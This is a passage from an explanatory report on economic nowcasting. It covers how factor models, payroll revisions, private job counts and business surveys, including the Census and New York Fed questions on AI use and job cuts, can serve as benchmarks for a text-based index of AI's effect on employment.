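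In the unemployment example, suppose the model treats the text reading of 4.8% as an outlier with s = 3. The reading's typical error becomes 0.9 instead of 0.3, its weight falls from 0.1 to 0.012, and the estimate rises only to 4.405%. If the shock is instead in the economy itself, the existing estimate becomes less certain. If that estimate's typical error rises to 0.3, the text gets a weight of 0.5 and the new estimate is 4.6%. The choice between these explanations depends largely on whether related series are also far from their predictions. This test works well for a recession but could fail with posts, because one viral story can cause a jump on several platforms at once and look like a shock to the economy.

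Almuzara and colleagues also added a slowly changing growth trend and a "COVID" factor that operates only from March to September 2020. They estimate the model on all data since 1985, whereas the old version used only the latest 15 years. They also publish ranges meant to contain the official figure with 50% and 68% probability.

### The relaunched model's record

To test the new version, Almuzara and colleagues calculated what it would have shown each week since 2006, using the data available at the time. The table shows their results converted to RMSFE, in percentage points of annualised growth, measured against the first official GDP figure.

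| Time before the GDP release | Old model, 2006 Q2 to 2019 Q4 | New model, 2006 Q2 to 2019 Q4 | New model, 2020 Q4 to 2023 Q1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| One month | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| One day | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2.8 |

In the New York Fed (2023) press release, Almuzara said that the new features "significantly improve the forecasting performance of the model". Before the pandemic the improvement was small. The RMSFE of the new model's final nowcast was about 0.93 times the old model's, and at one month the old model was very slightly better. The paper gives no results for the old model after 2019, although the bank designed the changes for that period.

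The new model did poorly in the ten quarters from late 2020 to early 2023. Its final nowcast had an RMSFE of 2.8, the same as guessing the period's average growth of 3.0% every quarter. Nobody could have known that average beforehand, but a nowcast made the day before the release should still do better. For the first quarter of 2022, the final nowcast was 4.1%, and the official figure was −1.4%.

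GDPNow was much more accurate than the Staff Nowcast, whose final misses in the nine quarters from the start of 2021 add up to 23 points, about twice GDPNow's total over 17 quarters. A likely reason is that GDPNow adds up the components of GDP, so it includes a swing in imports or inventories even if other series don't share it. A factor model treats such a swing mostly as noise, because a factor captures what many series have in common.

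The test on 2020 shows a different weakness. Liberty Street Economics reported that the second-quarter nowcast would have fallen to −143.1%, at an annual rate, in early May after the April jobs figures, then recovered to −36.6%. The first official figure was −32.9%. The 68% range narrowed from about 6.5 points after the bank re-estimated the model in April to 2.8 points at the end of the quarter, and the official figure fell outside that final range. The next quarter's final range was 2.7 points wide, and the nowcast missed by 8.2 points.

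Even this test gave the model an advantage, because its COVID factor runs from March to September 2020, and no one designing a model in April 2020 could have known the end date. Almuzara and colleagues therefore call the results "historical reconstructions". The results stop before the relaunch, so a real out-of-sample test would have to use the nowcasts that the bank has published each Friday since September 2023.

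Text data may help in this kind of comparison. Babii and colleagues used MIDAS regressions, which relate quarterly GDP directly to more frequent data, and shrank the coefficients of unhelpful series. Their nowcasts were at least as accurate as those from the New York Fed's old model, both when they used the same data as that model and when they added topics from *Wall Street Journal* articles, so part of the success came from the method rather than the text.

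### A daily index whose past keeps changing

The Aruoba-Diebold-Scotti (ADS) index comes from a factor model and has a value for every day. The Philadelphia Fed publishes it as a measure of US business conditions, with zero meaning average growth. Its inputs are GDP, initial jobless claims, payrolls, industrial production, incomes and sales. The index is the factor itself, so there is no official figure to check it against. An index of AI's effects would also lack one, which makes the ADS index a closer precedent for it than a GDP nowcast is.

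Bańbura and colleagues point out that the most frequent input to the ADS index is weekly. The equation for the factor fills in the days between, so the index can have daily values without daily data. According to Doelp and Stark's *Methodology for the Aruoba-Diebold-Scotti Business Conditions Index* (2025), the Philadelphia Fed updates the index whenever new or revised data on its components come out.

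Each update can change past values as well as the latest one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the index for 15 October is −0.5 with a typical error of 0.4, based mainly on initial claims. In November, October's payrolls and industrial production imply a value of −0.1 for the same day, with a typical error of 0.2. The new evidence gets a weight of 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04) = 0.8, so the index for 15 October rises to −0.18, which removes more than half of the apparent slowdown even though the claims figures have not changed.

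How much the real index is revised depends on how recent the day is. Econbrowser's *Real-time analysis of the Aruoba-Diebold-Scotti Business Conditions Index* describes a comparison of the values the Philadelphia Fed first reported with values calculated later from revised data. It judges the early values "pretty reliable", although some of the inputs had changed considerably. However, the comparison used the latest date in each update for which two indicators were available. It left out the most recent days, when the index depends on even less data, though those are the days for which people would want a daily index.

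In late June 2020, Diebold (2020), who helped create the index, found that it showed a return to growth in May. He warned that new data could still revise or eliminate this recovery. Readers can see such changes on the Philadelphia Fed's *Aruoba-Diebold-Scotti Business Conditions Index* page, which offers a file of every vintage of the index and a "tentacle plot" of the ten latest.

An analyst could build an AI index along these lines from posts about AI layoffs, employers' announcements and vacancies in occupations that AI can partly automate. Its factor would be whatever those series have in common, which might equally be AI's effect on jobs or press coverage of AI. The factor's scale would also be arbitrary, because doubling every loading and halving the factor leaves λ·f and the model's fit to the data unchanged. An analyst could therefore compare the index with its own average, but converting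 it into a number of jobs would require at least one series that measures jobs lost to AI.

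## US payroll figures, their revisions and the private counts beside them

A nowcast of US payrolls can be checked against an official figure, unlike the ADS index. But that figure is an estimate, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics revises it several times. When the bureau reported a loss of 6,000 jobs for November 2026, it also cut the gains for September and October by a combined 78,000, according to PBS News.

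### March 2025, from +228,000 to +67,000

The Bureau of Labor Statistics asks about 119,000 businesses and public agencies how many people were on their payroll. It generally has 9 to 16 days to collect answers before starting the first estimate, according to Manning and Mance, two of its economists, in *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics*. Answers keep arriving for another six weeks, and the Bureau uses them, along with recalculated seasonal factors, in a second and a third estimate. It then leaves the figure unchanged until the yearly *benchmark revision*, which corrects the survey against a near-complete count of jobs from unemployment insurance tax records. The table shows one month's figure at all four stages, using the Bureau's record of monthly revisions and the January 2026 edition of its jobs report, *The Employment Situation* (2026).

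| Published | Change in payrolls, March 2025 | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | +228,000 | First answers |
| May 2025 | +185,000 | Late answers, new seasonal factors |
| June 2025 | +120,000 | More late answers, new seasonal factors |
| February 2026 | +67,000 | Tax records, new seasonal factors |

The reason a yearly correction is necessary lies in how the Bureau calculates the monthly figure. Decker (2026), in *Measuring Payroll Employment*, describes the method, which in simplified form is:

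```
jobsₜ = jobsₜ₋₁ × (1 + gₜ) + bₜ
```

Here gₜ is the job growth rate at employers that answered in both months, and bₜ comes from a model of the jobs that new businesses add and closing ones remove. With 135 million private jobs, a gₜ of 0.05% adds 67,500 jobs. Each month's estimate builds on the one before, so errors accumulate. If gₜ were 0.05 percentage points too high every month for a year, the total would be about 810,000 too high, although no single month would look odd.

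Something similar happened in the year to March 2025, for which the benchmark revision lowered the number of jobs by 898,000. The Bureau spreads the correction evenly over the year instead of working out which months the errors arose in, so the survey's month-to-month movements, in Decker's words, "live on in the data forever". Even a fully revised monthly figure is still partly a survey estimate. To check how well an indicator tracked employment within a year, an analyst could use the tax records directly, since they include a count for every month.

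### How large the revisions are

Since 2003, the third estimate has differed from the first by an average of 51,000 jobs, up or down. Revisions of this size are not new, as the average was 61,000 between 1979 and 2003. But they have grown since the late 2010s. Decker calculates that revisions to private employment averaged 0.028% of all jobs in 2015 to 2019 and 0.065% in 2020 to 2025.

Revisions don't always go in one direction. The first figure for September 2026 was a gain of 29,000, which the Bureau raised to 60,000 in *The Employment Situation* (2026) for October. A month later it cut the gain to 3,000, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report (Payrolls and Unemployment)* (2026), and lowered October's from 165,000 to 144,000.

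The survey also has sampling error, so the Bureau treats a monthly change as statistically significant only if it is larger than about 122,000. November's loss of 6,000 differed from economists' forecast by 96,000, which is within that margin. The forecast may therefore have been roughly right about the actual change in jobs, even though it missed the survey's estimate.

Benchmark revisions are small as a percentage of all jobs but can be large compared with a year's job growth. In the ten years before 2025 they averaged 0.2% and never exceeded 0.3%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026). The March 2025 revision lowered employment by 0.5%, or 862,000 jobs before seasonal adjustment. The Bureau's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025) had already estimated a reduction of 911,000 in September 2025. The revised data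 reduced job growth during 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. The first estimates for January to August 2025 add up to 1,080,000 new jobs, the third estimates to 543,000, and the benchmarked figures to 156,000.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) shows a revision to March 2026 payroll employment of only −79,000, with the final figure due in February 2027. Larger errors in individual industries mostly cancelled out. The survey counted about 155,000 too many jobs in retail and 135,000 too few in transport and warehousing.

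The error in the information industry, which includes software publishing and film, matters for anyone looking for AI's effects. The tax records showed 87,000 more jobs there than the survey did, a difference of 3%, or about 7,000 jobs a month over the year. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the survey showed the industry losing about 6,000 jobs a month, which an analyst could easily have read as a sign that AI was replacing workers. The correction may remove that decline altogether. Some of the 87,000 could come from the Bureau moving companies from one industry to another, which it usually does in the first quarter. Either way, a text indicator that showed steady losses in the industry would have matched the monthly figures but perhaps not the final ones.

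### Falling response rates and the remedies

Manning and Mance report that fewer employers have responded to the survey in the 2020s. Some take part but answer late. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions*, the share of participating employers who answer in time for the first estimate has fallen since 2015, while the share who answer in time for the second and third has fallen less. The Bureau's researchers found no consistent pattern among the private employers who answer late, though government employers often do. Manning and Mance consider the revisions from late answers a strength of the survey, since they make the estimates more accurate.

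The other part of the problem is employers who never take part, which late answers can't fix. Decker finds that the Bureau has struggled to recruit businesses and that the share of its whole sample that responds has declined markedly. If these employers are growing more slowly than the rest, the third estimate will be too high as well.

Congress's Joint Economic Committee concluded that the final monthly estimate had not become less accurate. Decker is less confident, and the 2025 benchmark revision supports him. Only 14% of that revision came from errors in the model of new and closing businesses. The rest came mainly from employers who didn't answer the survey, or whose answers differed from their tax records.

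The Bureau relies on the model because a new business takes at least a year to enter the survey. In 2025 the model accounted for more than 70% of the private job growth the Bureau initially published. It extrapolates from about five years of tax records, and since the January 2026 figures the Bureau has also adjusted it each month to what surveyed employers report. The Bureau had earlier applied this adjustment to the figures for April to October 2024, which made the 2025 benchmark revision smaller by about 200,000 jobs. Decker warns that the adjustment may exaggerate random monthly movements in the survey. The adjustment also assumes that new businesses resemble existing ones. If AI led start-ups to hire fewer people while established companies kept hiring as before, the Bureau might not detect the change until the tax records arrived.

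Decker discusses other remedies, including a larger sample, more frequent benchmark revisions and tax data. The Bureau estimated in 2015 that adding 85,000 employer accounts would cost $16 million a year. Answering the payroll survey is compulsory in only five states and Puerto Rico. Tax data can also make official counts much more frequent, as in Australia, where the statistical office published weekly payroll statistics from tax withholding records between January 2020 and March 2025.

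### Whether revisions are news or noise

A revision can mean two different things about the first estimate. The economists Gregory Mankiw and Matthew Shapiro devised a test in 1986 to tell them apart for US output figures. The revision is *news* if the first estimate made the best use of the information available and the Bureau later learned something new. It is *noise* if the first estimate was the later figure plus a random error. (In the New York Fed's breakdown of its nowcast, "news" means the surprise in a data release, which is a different thing.)

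```
revision = later figure − first estimate

News:   corr(revision, first estimate) = 0    corr(revision, later figure) > 0
Noise:  corr(revision, first estimate) < 0    corr(revision, later figure) = 0
```

If revisions are noise, an unusually high first estimate probably contains a positive error and tends to be revised down, so a forecaster can improve on it by moving it toward the average. Suppose true monthly changes have an average of 100,000 and a standard deviation of 100,000, and the error has a standard deviation of 50,000. The best forecast is then the average plus 80% of the first estimate's distance from it, because 100² / (100² + 50²) is 0.8. A first estimate of 200,000 becomes a forecast of 180,000. If revisions are news, no such rule can improve on the first estimate.

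From January 2024 to August 2025, the Bureau's figures give a correlation of −0.07 between the revision and the first estimate, and 0.51 between the revision and the third estimate. With only 20 months of data, chance alone could easily produce a correlation of 0.2 in either direction. The first correlation is therefore indistinguishable from zero and the second probably isn't, which is the pattern for news.

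But news should also average out to zero, and these revisions did not. They lowered the estimate in 14 of the 20 months, and the average revision across all 20 was a cut of 39,000 jobs, with a standard error of 13,000. The Bureau's first estimates were therefore too high on average, and someone could eventually have noticed this and corrected for it. Such a correction would have been risky, because the pattern might not last. In late 2026, the Bureau raised its estimate for August from 133,000 to 186,000.

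If revisions are mostly news, a text indicator might predict them, but only if the posts contain information that the first employers to respond to the survey did not provide. Posts by staff at companies that respond late, or never, could contain such information.

### Choosing a vintage to score against

The choice of official figure can reverse the result of a test. The table gives the RMSFE of two very simple nowcasts for January to August 2025 against three vintages. One nowcast predicts a gain of 150,000 jobs every month, and the other predicts 50,000.

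| Nowcast for every month | Against first estimates | Against third estimates | Against benchmarked figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| +150,000 | 61,000 | 103,000 | 143,000 |
| +50,000 | 103,000 | 65,000 | 65,000 |

The lower guess has a relative RMSFE of 1.7 against the first estimates and 0.46 against the benchmarked figures. Someone who chose the vintage after seeing both results could make either guess look clearly better.

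A trader who has to anticipate Friday's announcement should use the first estimate. The benchmarked figure is better for measuring how many jobs exist, although it takes up to two years to appear. The first estimate of a month's payrolls depends partly on which employers answered quickly, so a model fitted to first estimates will also fit the peculiarities of those employers. The errors in the payroll figures for the information industry are a good reason to wait for the benchmark when studying AI's effects on an industry.

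A test also needs the right vintages of its inputs. Dean Croushore and Tom Stark built an archive of vintages for US economic data. The Bureau offers one for payrolls, *CES Vintage Data Information*, with every figure published since May 2003.

Using revised payroll figures in a test can make an indicator look better than it was, because the benchmark model it competes with looks worse. Suppose the benchmark predicts the same change as last month. On 1 May 2025 the latest figure, for March, was a gain of 228,000, so the model would have predicted 228,000 for April and missed the first estimate of 177,000 by 51,000. A researcher who downloads the data today finds 67,000 for March, so the model appears to miss the same first estimate by 110,000.

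### The missing month of October 2025

The government shutdown in autumn 2025 left a gap in the data that has been only partly filled. The Bureau did not collect October's household survey, which supplies the unemployment rate, and tables published in November 2026 still show a dash for that month's rate. In *The Employment Situation* (2025), the Bureau had to compare the November 2025 rate of 4.6% with September's.

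Employers could still report their October payroll numbers afterwards. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' records have no first estimate for October and no second estimate for September. October's first published figure, a loss of 105,000 jobs, came out with November's. The Bureau revised it to a loss of 173,000 a month later, and the benchmark revision changed it to a loss of 140,000.

There is no official unemployment rate for October 2025, so an analyst can never check a nowcast from that month's posts against one. To fit a model, the analyst can fill the gap with the average of the September and November rates, but should leave October out of the score. Otherwise the nowcast would score better for matching the analyst's own guess. For payrolls, an analyst testing against first estimates has to either skip October or use the figure published late and state that it was late.

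One advantage of private job counts is that they continued during the shutdown, but they don't necessarily cover the same workers as the official payroll figures. In October 2025, private employment rose by 13,000 while government employment fell by 153,000, so a perfect count of private-sector jobs would have shown a small gain in a month when total employment fell by 140,000.

### ADP's count from payroll records

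ADP runs payrolls for other businesses and publishes a monthly estimate of private employment, usually two days before the official report. The estimate comes from the records of half a million employers with more than 26 million employees, according to *Five things to know about the January ADP employment report* (Richardson and Decker, 2026). (Tim Decker of ADP is not the Decker who wrote *Measuring Payroll Employment*.) ADP's records cover about a fifth of private employment, a share similar to that of the Bureau's own private-sector sample. Researchers have also used such payroll records to follow workers whose jobs are exposed to AI.

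The Bureau draws its sample of employers at random from tax records, while ADP's sample is made up of the employers that buy its services, which the Richmond Fed's *Monthly Job Reports* calls a convenience sample. To correct for this, ADP weights employers by industry, size and location. Construction workers make up 4.6% of its sample, according to ADP Research. If they made up 6% of private employment, each one in the sample would count as about 1.3 workers.

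Weights of this kind can't correct for differences within a group. ADP Research acknowledges that ADP's customers tend to grow faster than other businesses, and giving a fast-growing builder with 50 employees a weight of 1.3 doesn't make its growth typical of builders that size. ADP therefore also uses the tax records to adjust its customers' growth rates. An analyst who reweights social media users by age would have the same problem, because people who post about losing a job may differ from people of the same age who don't.

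The adjustment can be large. In autumn 2025, ADP (2025) used new tax records to revise its August figure from a gain of 54,000 to a loss of 3,000, and to lower its September figure by 43,000. The Bureau's August figure for all jobs, including government, went from a gain of 22,000 to a loss of 26,000 in its third estimate and a loss of 70,000 after the benchmark revision. The official figure thus later moved in the same direction as ADP's, and the Bureau built the tax records into its own series about four months after ADP used them.

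Both series now contain corrections from the same tax records, so today's versions will agree more closely than the originals did. A fair test of ADP's figures as a predictor has to use the ones ADP published at the time.

Those original figures were not very close to the official ones in autumn 2026. The table compares ADP's estimates with the Bureau's private-sector figures. The ADP estimates come from EconoTimes' *ADP Says U.S. Private Employers Added 86,000 Jobs in October* (2026) and Kazin's *Private sector added 76,000 jobs in November, below expectations, ADP says* (2026). The Bureau's November figure comes from Rainey.

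| Month in 2026 | ADP, first figure | ADP, revised | Bureau of Labor Statistics, private jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | +90,000 | +86,000 | +78,000 (second estimate) |
| October | +86,000 | +67,000 | +159,000 (first estimate) |
| November | +76,000 | | +6,000 (first estimate) |

ADP's first figure was 73,000 below the official one in October and 70,000 above it in November. ADP's revision for October widened the difference. Over the three months, its latest figures total 229,000 and the Bureau's total 243,000, a much smaller gap. The December report's cuts to September and October would widen that gap if they fell mainly on private jobs. Still, the comparison suggests the two sources agree better about the trend than about individual months. ADP's figures also vary far less from month to month, and part of the official variation is sampling error.

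ADP also publishes a weekly series, the NER Pulse. Although it has actual payroll records, ADP (2026) waits two weeks for more complete data and then averages over four weeks, so consecutive values share three of their four weeks. When the average rose from 33,000 jobs a week to 42,250 at the start of May 2026, the newest week must have been about 37,000 jobs higher than the week it replaced, unless ADP had revised the other three weeks. Past values can also change. In November, ADP lowered an earlier figure by 500 jobs a week without giving a reason, according to EconoTimes' *ADP Puts U.S. Private Hiring at 23,750 Jobs a Week* (2026).

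### Revelio Labs' count from online profiles

Revelio Labs, a workforce analytics company, estimates employment from more than 100 million online professional profiles. The profiles cover about two-thirds of employed people in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Revelio Labs Estimates U.S. Nonfarm Employment Rose by 37,600 Jobs in November* (2026). Of the sources in this section, these profiles are the most similar to social media posts, because they contain what people write about their own jobs. People can be slow to update a profile, especially after losing a job, whereas a payroll record changes when the employer stops paying them.

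Revelio estimated that the US gained 37,600 jobs in November 2026. The official report, published a day later, showed a loss of 6,000. Revelio's estimate was off by 43,600, compared with 70,000 for ADP's estimate of private jobs and 96,000 for the economists' forecast. All three errors are smaller than the 122,000 jobs that the Bureau requires for a significant change, so one month can't show which source is best.

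Most of Revelio's miss came from government. It estimated that public administration had added 26,700 jobs, while the Bureau reported that government had cut 12,000. The categories differ somewhat because the Bureau's also includes public schools. Revelio's estimates for all other sectors add up to a gain of 10,900, close to the Bureau's private-sector figure of 6,000. The construction figures were also similar, at 6,700 from Revelio and 8,000 from the Bureau. In leisure and hospitality, Revelio estimated a loss of 6,900 jobs, while the Bureau reported a loss of 31,000. Waiters and hotel cleaners are probably less likely than office workers to keep a professional profile, so Revelio has less data on them.

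The two sources differ much more over a longer period. Revelio estimated that employment rose by 119,900 in the year to November 2026, while the Bureau's monthly figures imply a gain of roughly 750,000. The tax records available so far favour the Bureau, since they put its total for March 2026 only 79,000 too high, but they cover only the first four months of that year. A source can therefore come within 44,000 jobs of the official figure in one month and still differ from it by more than 600,000 over twelve. Small monthly errors can add up to a gap this large if most go in the same direction, and a test that scores each month separately gives them little weight.

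## Business surveys and professional forecasts as nowcasts

ADP and Revelio Labs try to count jobs, while most business surveys ask the easier question of whether a firm's employment, orders or prices rose, fell or stayed the same. The US Census Bureau and several regional Federal Reserve banks now also ask firms about AI. The firms' answers are the closest thing to an official figure for AI's effect on employment, though these surveys count firms rather than jobs.

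### How answers become an index

A *diffusion index* turns three possible answers into one number. It adds the share of firms reporting an increase to half the share reporting no change:

```
index = 100 × ( share "increased" + 0.5 × share "no change" )
```

The index formula, from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), adds the percentage of firms reporting an increase to half the percentage reporting no change. An index of 50 means that as many firms reported an increase as a decrease. In a supplement to that survey, which ran from November 2025 to February 2026, the Bureau asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over the last six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 2.3% of firms said AI had increased it, 2.0% said AI had decreased it, and 95.7% reported no change, which gives an index of 50.15. Two years earlier,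 the answers were 2.8%, 2.6% and 94.6%, and the index was 50.1.

Both values indicate a tiny net increase, but the index does not measure how large each change was. If the firms were all the same size, and those reporting an increase had grown by 5% while those reporting a decrease had shrunk by 20%, their total employment would have fallen by about 0.3%, even though the index was above 50. For ordinary questions, a regression against official employment figures can convert index points into jobs, but there are no such figures for the AI question.

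### Why surveys matter most early in a quarter

Surveys are useful mainly because they come out first, which is why the Philadelphia Fed's survey was among the most informative releases in the test by Giannone and colleagues. The weighting rule from the New York Fed section shows how a survey's influence falls as other data arrive. Suppose a survey alone predicts quarterly growth with a typical error of 1.5 percentage points. At the start of the quarter, the other data leave an error of 2.0 points, so the survey gets a weight of 2.0² / (2.0² + 1.5²), or 0.64. Two months later, figures for production, sales and employment have cut that error to 0.8 points. A new survey of the same quality then gets a weight of only 0.22, because the estimate without it is already much more accurate.

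Posts should follow the same pattern, which would make them most useful in the early weeks, when surveys are also most useful. Finding that posts improve a nowcast made without any surveys is therefore only weak evidence of their value.

### The consensus forecast as a benchmark

The *consensus forecast* is the median estimate of professional forecasters just before a release. Zhao and colleagues take the consensus from Bloomberg, which collects estimates in the final week from traders, portfolio managers, think tanks and academics. These forecasters can use every published survey, the weekly jobless claims figures, ADP's employment count and any private data their employers buy, whereas a simple time-series model uses only past values of the series it predicts.

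Beating the time-series model is therefore a weak result. In a month with a well-publicised wave of layoffs, anyone who reads the newspapers could do it, and so could an index of posts by newspaper readers. Financial markets offer some evidence that the consensus forecast is harder to beat. Research that Zhao and colleagues cite finds that share prices respond to the gap between the released figure and the consensus, because prices already reflect the consensus.

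An indicator can add to the consensus without being more accurate than it. Suppose a time-series model typically misses payrolls by 100,000 jobs, the consensus by 70,000 and a text nowcast by 85,000. The text nowcast has a relative RMSFE of 0.85 against the time-series model and 1.21 against the consensus. If its errors are independent of the consensus's errors, an average with a weight of 0.40 on the text would still cut the typical miss from 70,000 to 54,000. If the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.82, the best weight on the text is zero. A regression over past releases can tell these cases apart:

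```
release − consensus = a + b · (text nowcast − consensus) + error
```

The coefficient b is the weight the text should get, and b = 0 means that forecasters already had the information. The nowcast and the consensus have to date from the same time. If the nowcast is made on the 10th of the month and the consensus is collected three weeks later, the consensus can draw on newer information.

The consensus forecast can also be badly wrong, as it was for payrolls in November 2026, but it is published, so anyone can check it against the outcome. For AI's effect on employment, the nearest equivalent is surveys of executives and firms.

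### The Census Bureau's question on AI

The US Census Bureau sends the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. It splits a yearly sample of 1.2 million businesses into six groups, so each business receives the survey every twelve weeks. Responding is voluntary, and *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 20,000 firms replied per round in late 2025. The Bureau weights the replies by state, industry and number of employees.

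The Bureau's main AI question is whether the firm used AI in the last two weeks. The Bureau has changed the question's wording twice, and Willison (2026) documents the versions in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. The figures in the table come from the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tabulates the Bureau's data.

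| Asked from | Key words of the question | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI "in producing goods or services" | About 10% by late 2025 |
| 17 November 2025 | AI "in any of its business functions" | 17.3% at first, 24.6% by early October 2026 |
| 19 October 2026 | "Super Intelligence or SI", formerly AI, in any business function | 24.2%, then 25.0% |

The first change broke the series. Some of the jump from 10% to 17% could be real growth, because the government shutdown had also stopped the survey for six weeks. But use had risen by only 3.9 percentage points over the previous year, a pace that would add about 0.6 points in the eight weeks between the two rounds. An analyst cannot repair the break by multiplying the old series by a constant, because the size of the jump varied by industry. Allen reports that measured use rose by 47% in professional services and by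 159% in manufacturing.

The second change followed an executive order renaming the technology, and its effect looks much smaller. Under the previous wording, reported use had been rising by about 0.3 points per round. If that trend had continued, the figures would have been 24.9% and 25.2%, less than a point above the actual ones. With 20,000 replies, chance alone moves the difference between two rounds by at least 0.4 points. The share of firms answering "do not know" was 10–11% in late 2025 and 13.9% in the data described in IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), though nobody has established that the new name caused the rise. The Bureau could check by comparing the same firms' answers before and after the change. The renaming could also affect a text index, because a keyword search for "AI" would miss people who start writing "SI".

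Whether a survey counts firms or workers affects the measured rate of AI use even more than the wording does. At the end of 2025, BTOS found that 18% of firms used AI. In a survey of workers, 41% used generative AI at work, and the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that used AI. Allen attributes most of the difference to whom each survey represents. Firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of all firms but provide 56% of the jobs, and they use AI most. Willison's average of six rounds to early October 2026 puts the share of these firms using AI at 40.7%.

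### How rare job cuts are in the answers

The Bureau has asked about AI's effect on employment only in its two supplements. About 117,000 businesses answered the second, a response rate of around 10% (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*).

The 2.0% reporting a decrease could be a share of all firms, in which case about one in nine firms using AI had cut jobs because of it, or a share of only the firms using AI, in which case one in fifty had. The first supplement suggests it is a share of users. In that round, 5.4% of respondents reported some change in employment, but only about 5% of all firms used AI. For the 5.4% to be a share of all firms, every user and some non-users would have to have reported a change.

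On that reading, firms that use AI and cut jobs rose from 0.13% to 0.36% of all firms, even though the share of AI users cutting jobs fell from 2.6% to 2.0%. Some of that rise comes from the broader wording of the new question. With the old question's 10% adoption rate, the 0.36% would be 0.20%.

How much a firm uses and invests in AI may also be more useful to track than whether it uses AI at all. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) links job cuts to using AI in more business functions and to investing more in it. After accounting for both factors, the paper finds no significant link between job cuts and workers' use of AI for their own tasks.

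### What firms tell the regional Federal Reserve banks

The New York Fed surveys manufacturers and service firms in its region every month and adds special questions four or five times a year, according to its *Regional Business Surveys* page. Each August since 2024, it has asked firms whether they used AI in their business processes in the past six months and how they changed their workforce as a result. The table shows service firms' answers, taken from the New York Fed's *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025) and *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026).

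| Service firms, past six months | August 2024 | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI (share of all service firms) | 25% | 40% | 61% |
| Laid off workers because of AI (share of users) | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| Hired fewer workers because of AI (share of users) | Not asked | 12% | 15% |

In 2026, almost four times as many firms had held back on hiring as had laid people off. Posts about dismissals don't reveal this held-back hiring. About 13% of AI-using service firms said they had hired more people because of AI. If no firm reported both hiring more and holding back, the diffusion index for hiring would be 49, which suggests almost no change even though more than a quarter of these firms had changed their hiring. No manufacturer reported layoffs because of AI in 2025 or 2026.

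The layoff figures fluctuate, which is likely in a small survey. If 100 AI-using service firms had answered, the difference between 1% and 4% would be three firms.

Firms have also been poor at predicting their own layoffs. In August 2024 and again in August 2025, about 13% of service firms expected to lay off workers because of AI within six months. In the next surveys, 1% and 4% reported doing so. The periods don't match exactly, since each August survey covers only the latest six months, but the expectations were far too high both times.

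That is a reason to be cautious about executives' longer forecasts. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment over the past three years, yet on average they expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three. Employees expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 executives, who also expected small net declines in employment. A 0.7% cut to the 135 million US private-sector jobs would be about 26,000 jobs a month for three years, which is well within the payroll survey's margin of error, so the executives could be right without any single jobs report showing it.

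The surveys provide much less evidence about AI's effect on prices. BTOS and the New York Fed's monthly surveys both include general questions about prices, but the New York Fed's 2026 results on AI cover only use, investment and staffing. An analyst could compare the price changes reported by AI users with those reported by other firms. But the two groups differ in size and industry, so the comparison would not isolate AI's effect.

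### Whether a survey could anchor a text series

A slow survey can set the level of an index while posts supply the movements in between:

```
estimate today = survey share × ( posts today / average posts in the survey period )
```

Suppose 4% of AI-using firms reported layoffs over six months in which people wrote an average of 80 posts a day about losing a job to AI. If the average later rises to 100, the estimated share of firms with layoffs rises to 5%. Calibrating the post count to the survey resembles the way the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses tax records to correct its payroll survey, and it would stop errors caused by changes in who posts from accumulating for years.

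The formula assumes that the number of posts per layoff stays the same until the next survey. If people become quicker to blame AI, the estimate rises even if layoffs do not, and the analyst finds out up to a year later with the New York Fed's survey or about two years later with the Census supplements. The New York Fed's survey has produced three readings so far and the Census supplements two, too few to test whether posts and survey answers move together. The surveys also count firms rather than jobs, so a firm that dismisses 5,000 people counts once but could prompt thousands of posts. Weighting firms by employment would reduce this problem, but the surveys would still not measure how many jobs each firm cut.

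Asking the employment question every two weeks would be of limited help because sampling error would obscure small changes between rounds. About 5,000 of the 20,000 firms replying in a round use AI. If 2% of them report job cuts, that share would have to change by almost 0.6 percentage points between rounds, over a quarter of its level, for the change to be statistically significant. Pooling six rounds would reduce this threshold to about 0.2 points, but would produce only one new figure every twelve weeks. Four of these pooled readings a year, with fixed wording, would probably make the best anchor.

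Better sampling would not make firms' answers more accurate. Firms know more than dismissed workers about why a job disappeared, but executives may now feel pressure to present AI as a source of efficiency, as Allen notes. They also see only their own firm. The Atlanta Fed (2026) considers its survey-based estimates of AI's effect on employment too pessimistic, partly because they leave out the extra demand for goods and workers that higher productivity would create. Surveys can also understate job losses. For example, a translation agency that closed because its customers switched to AI would drop out of the BTOS sample. The sample in use until July 2026 also leaves out new firms, because it came from a 2023 business register.

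In *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, Beech (2026) points out that online vacancies exclude jobs filled by referral or internal promotion, and that one analysis found 18–22% of listings were for positions the employer never meant to fill. She writes that no single source reliably identifies firms that shrink by not replacing people who leave. The Census Bureau holds records linking workers to employers, but has not linked them to the BTOS answers on AI. Linking them would show whether firms that report AI-related cuts shrink more than similar firms, and by how many jobs, though with a delay of four to six months.

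## Twitter indicators that stopped tracking the economy

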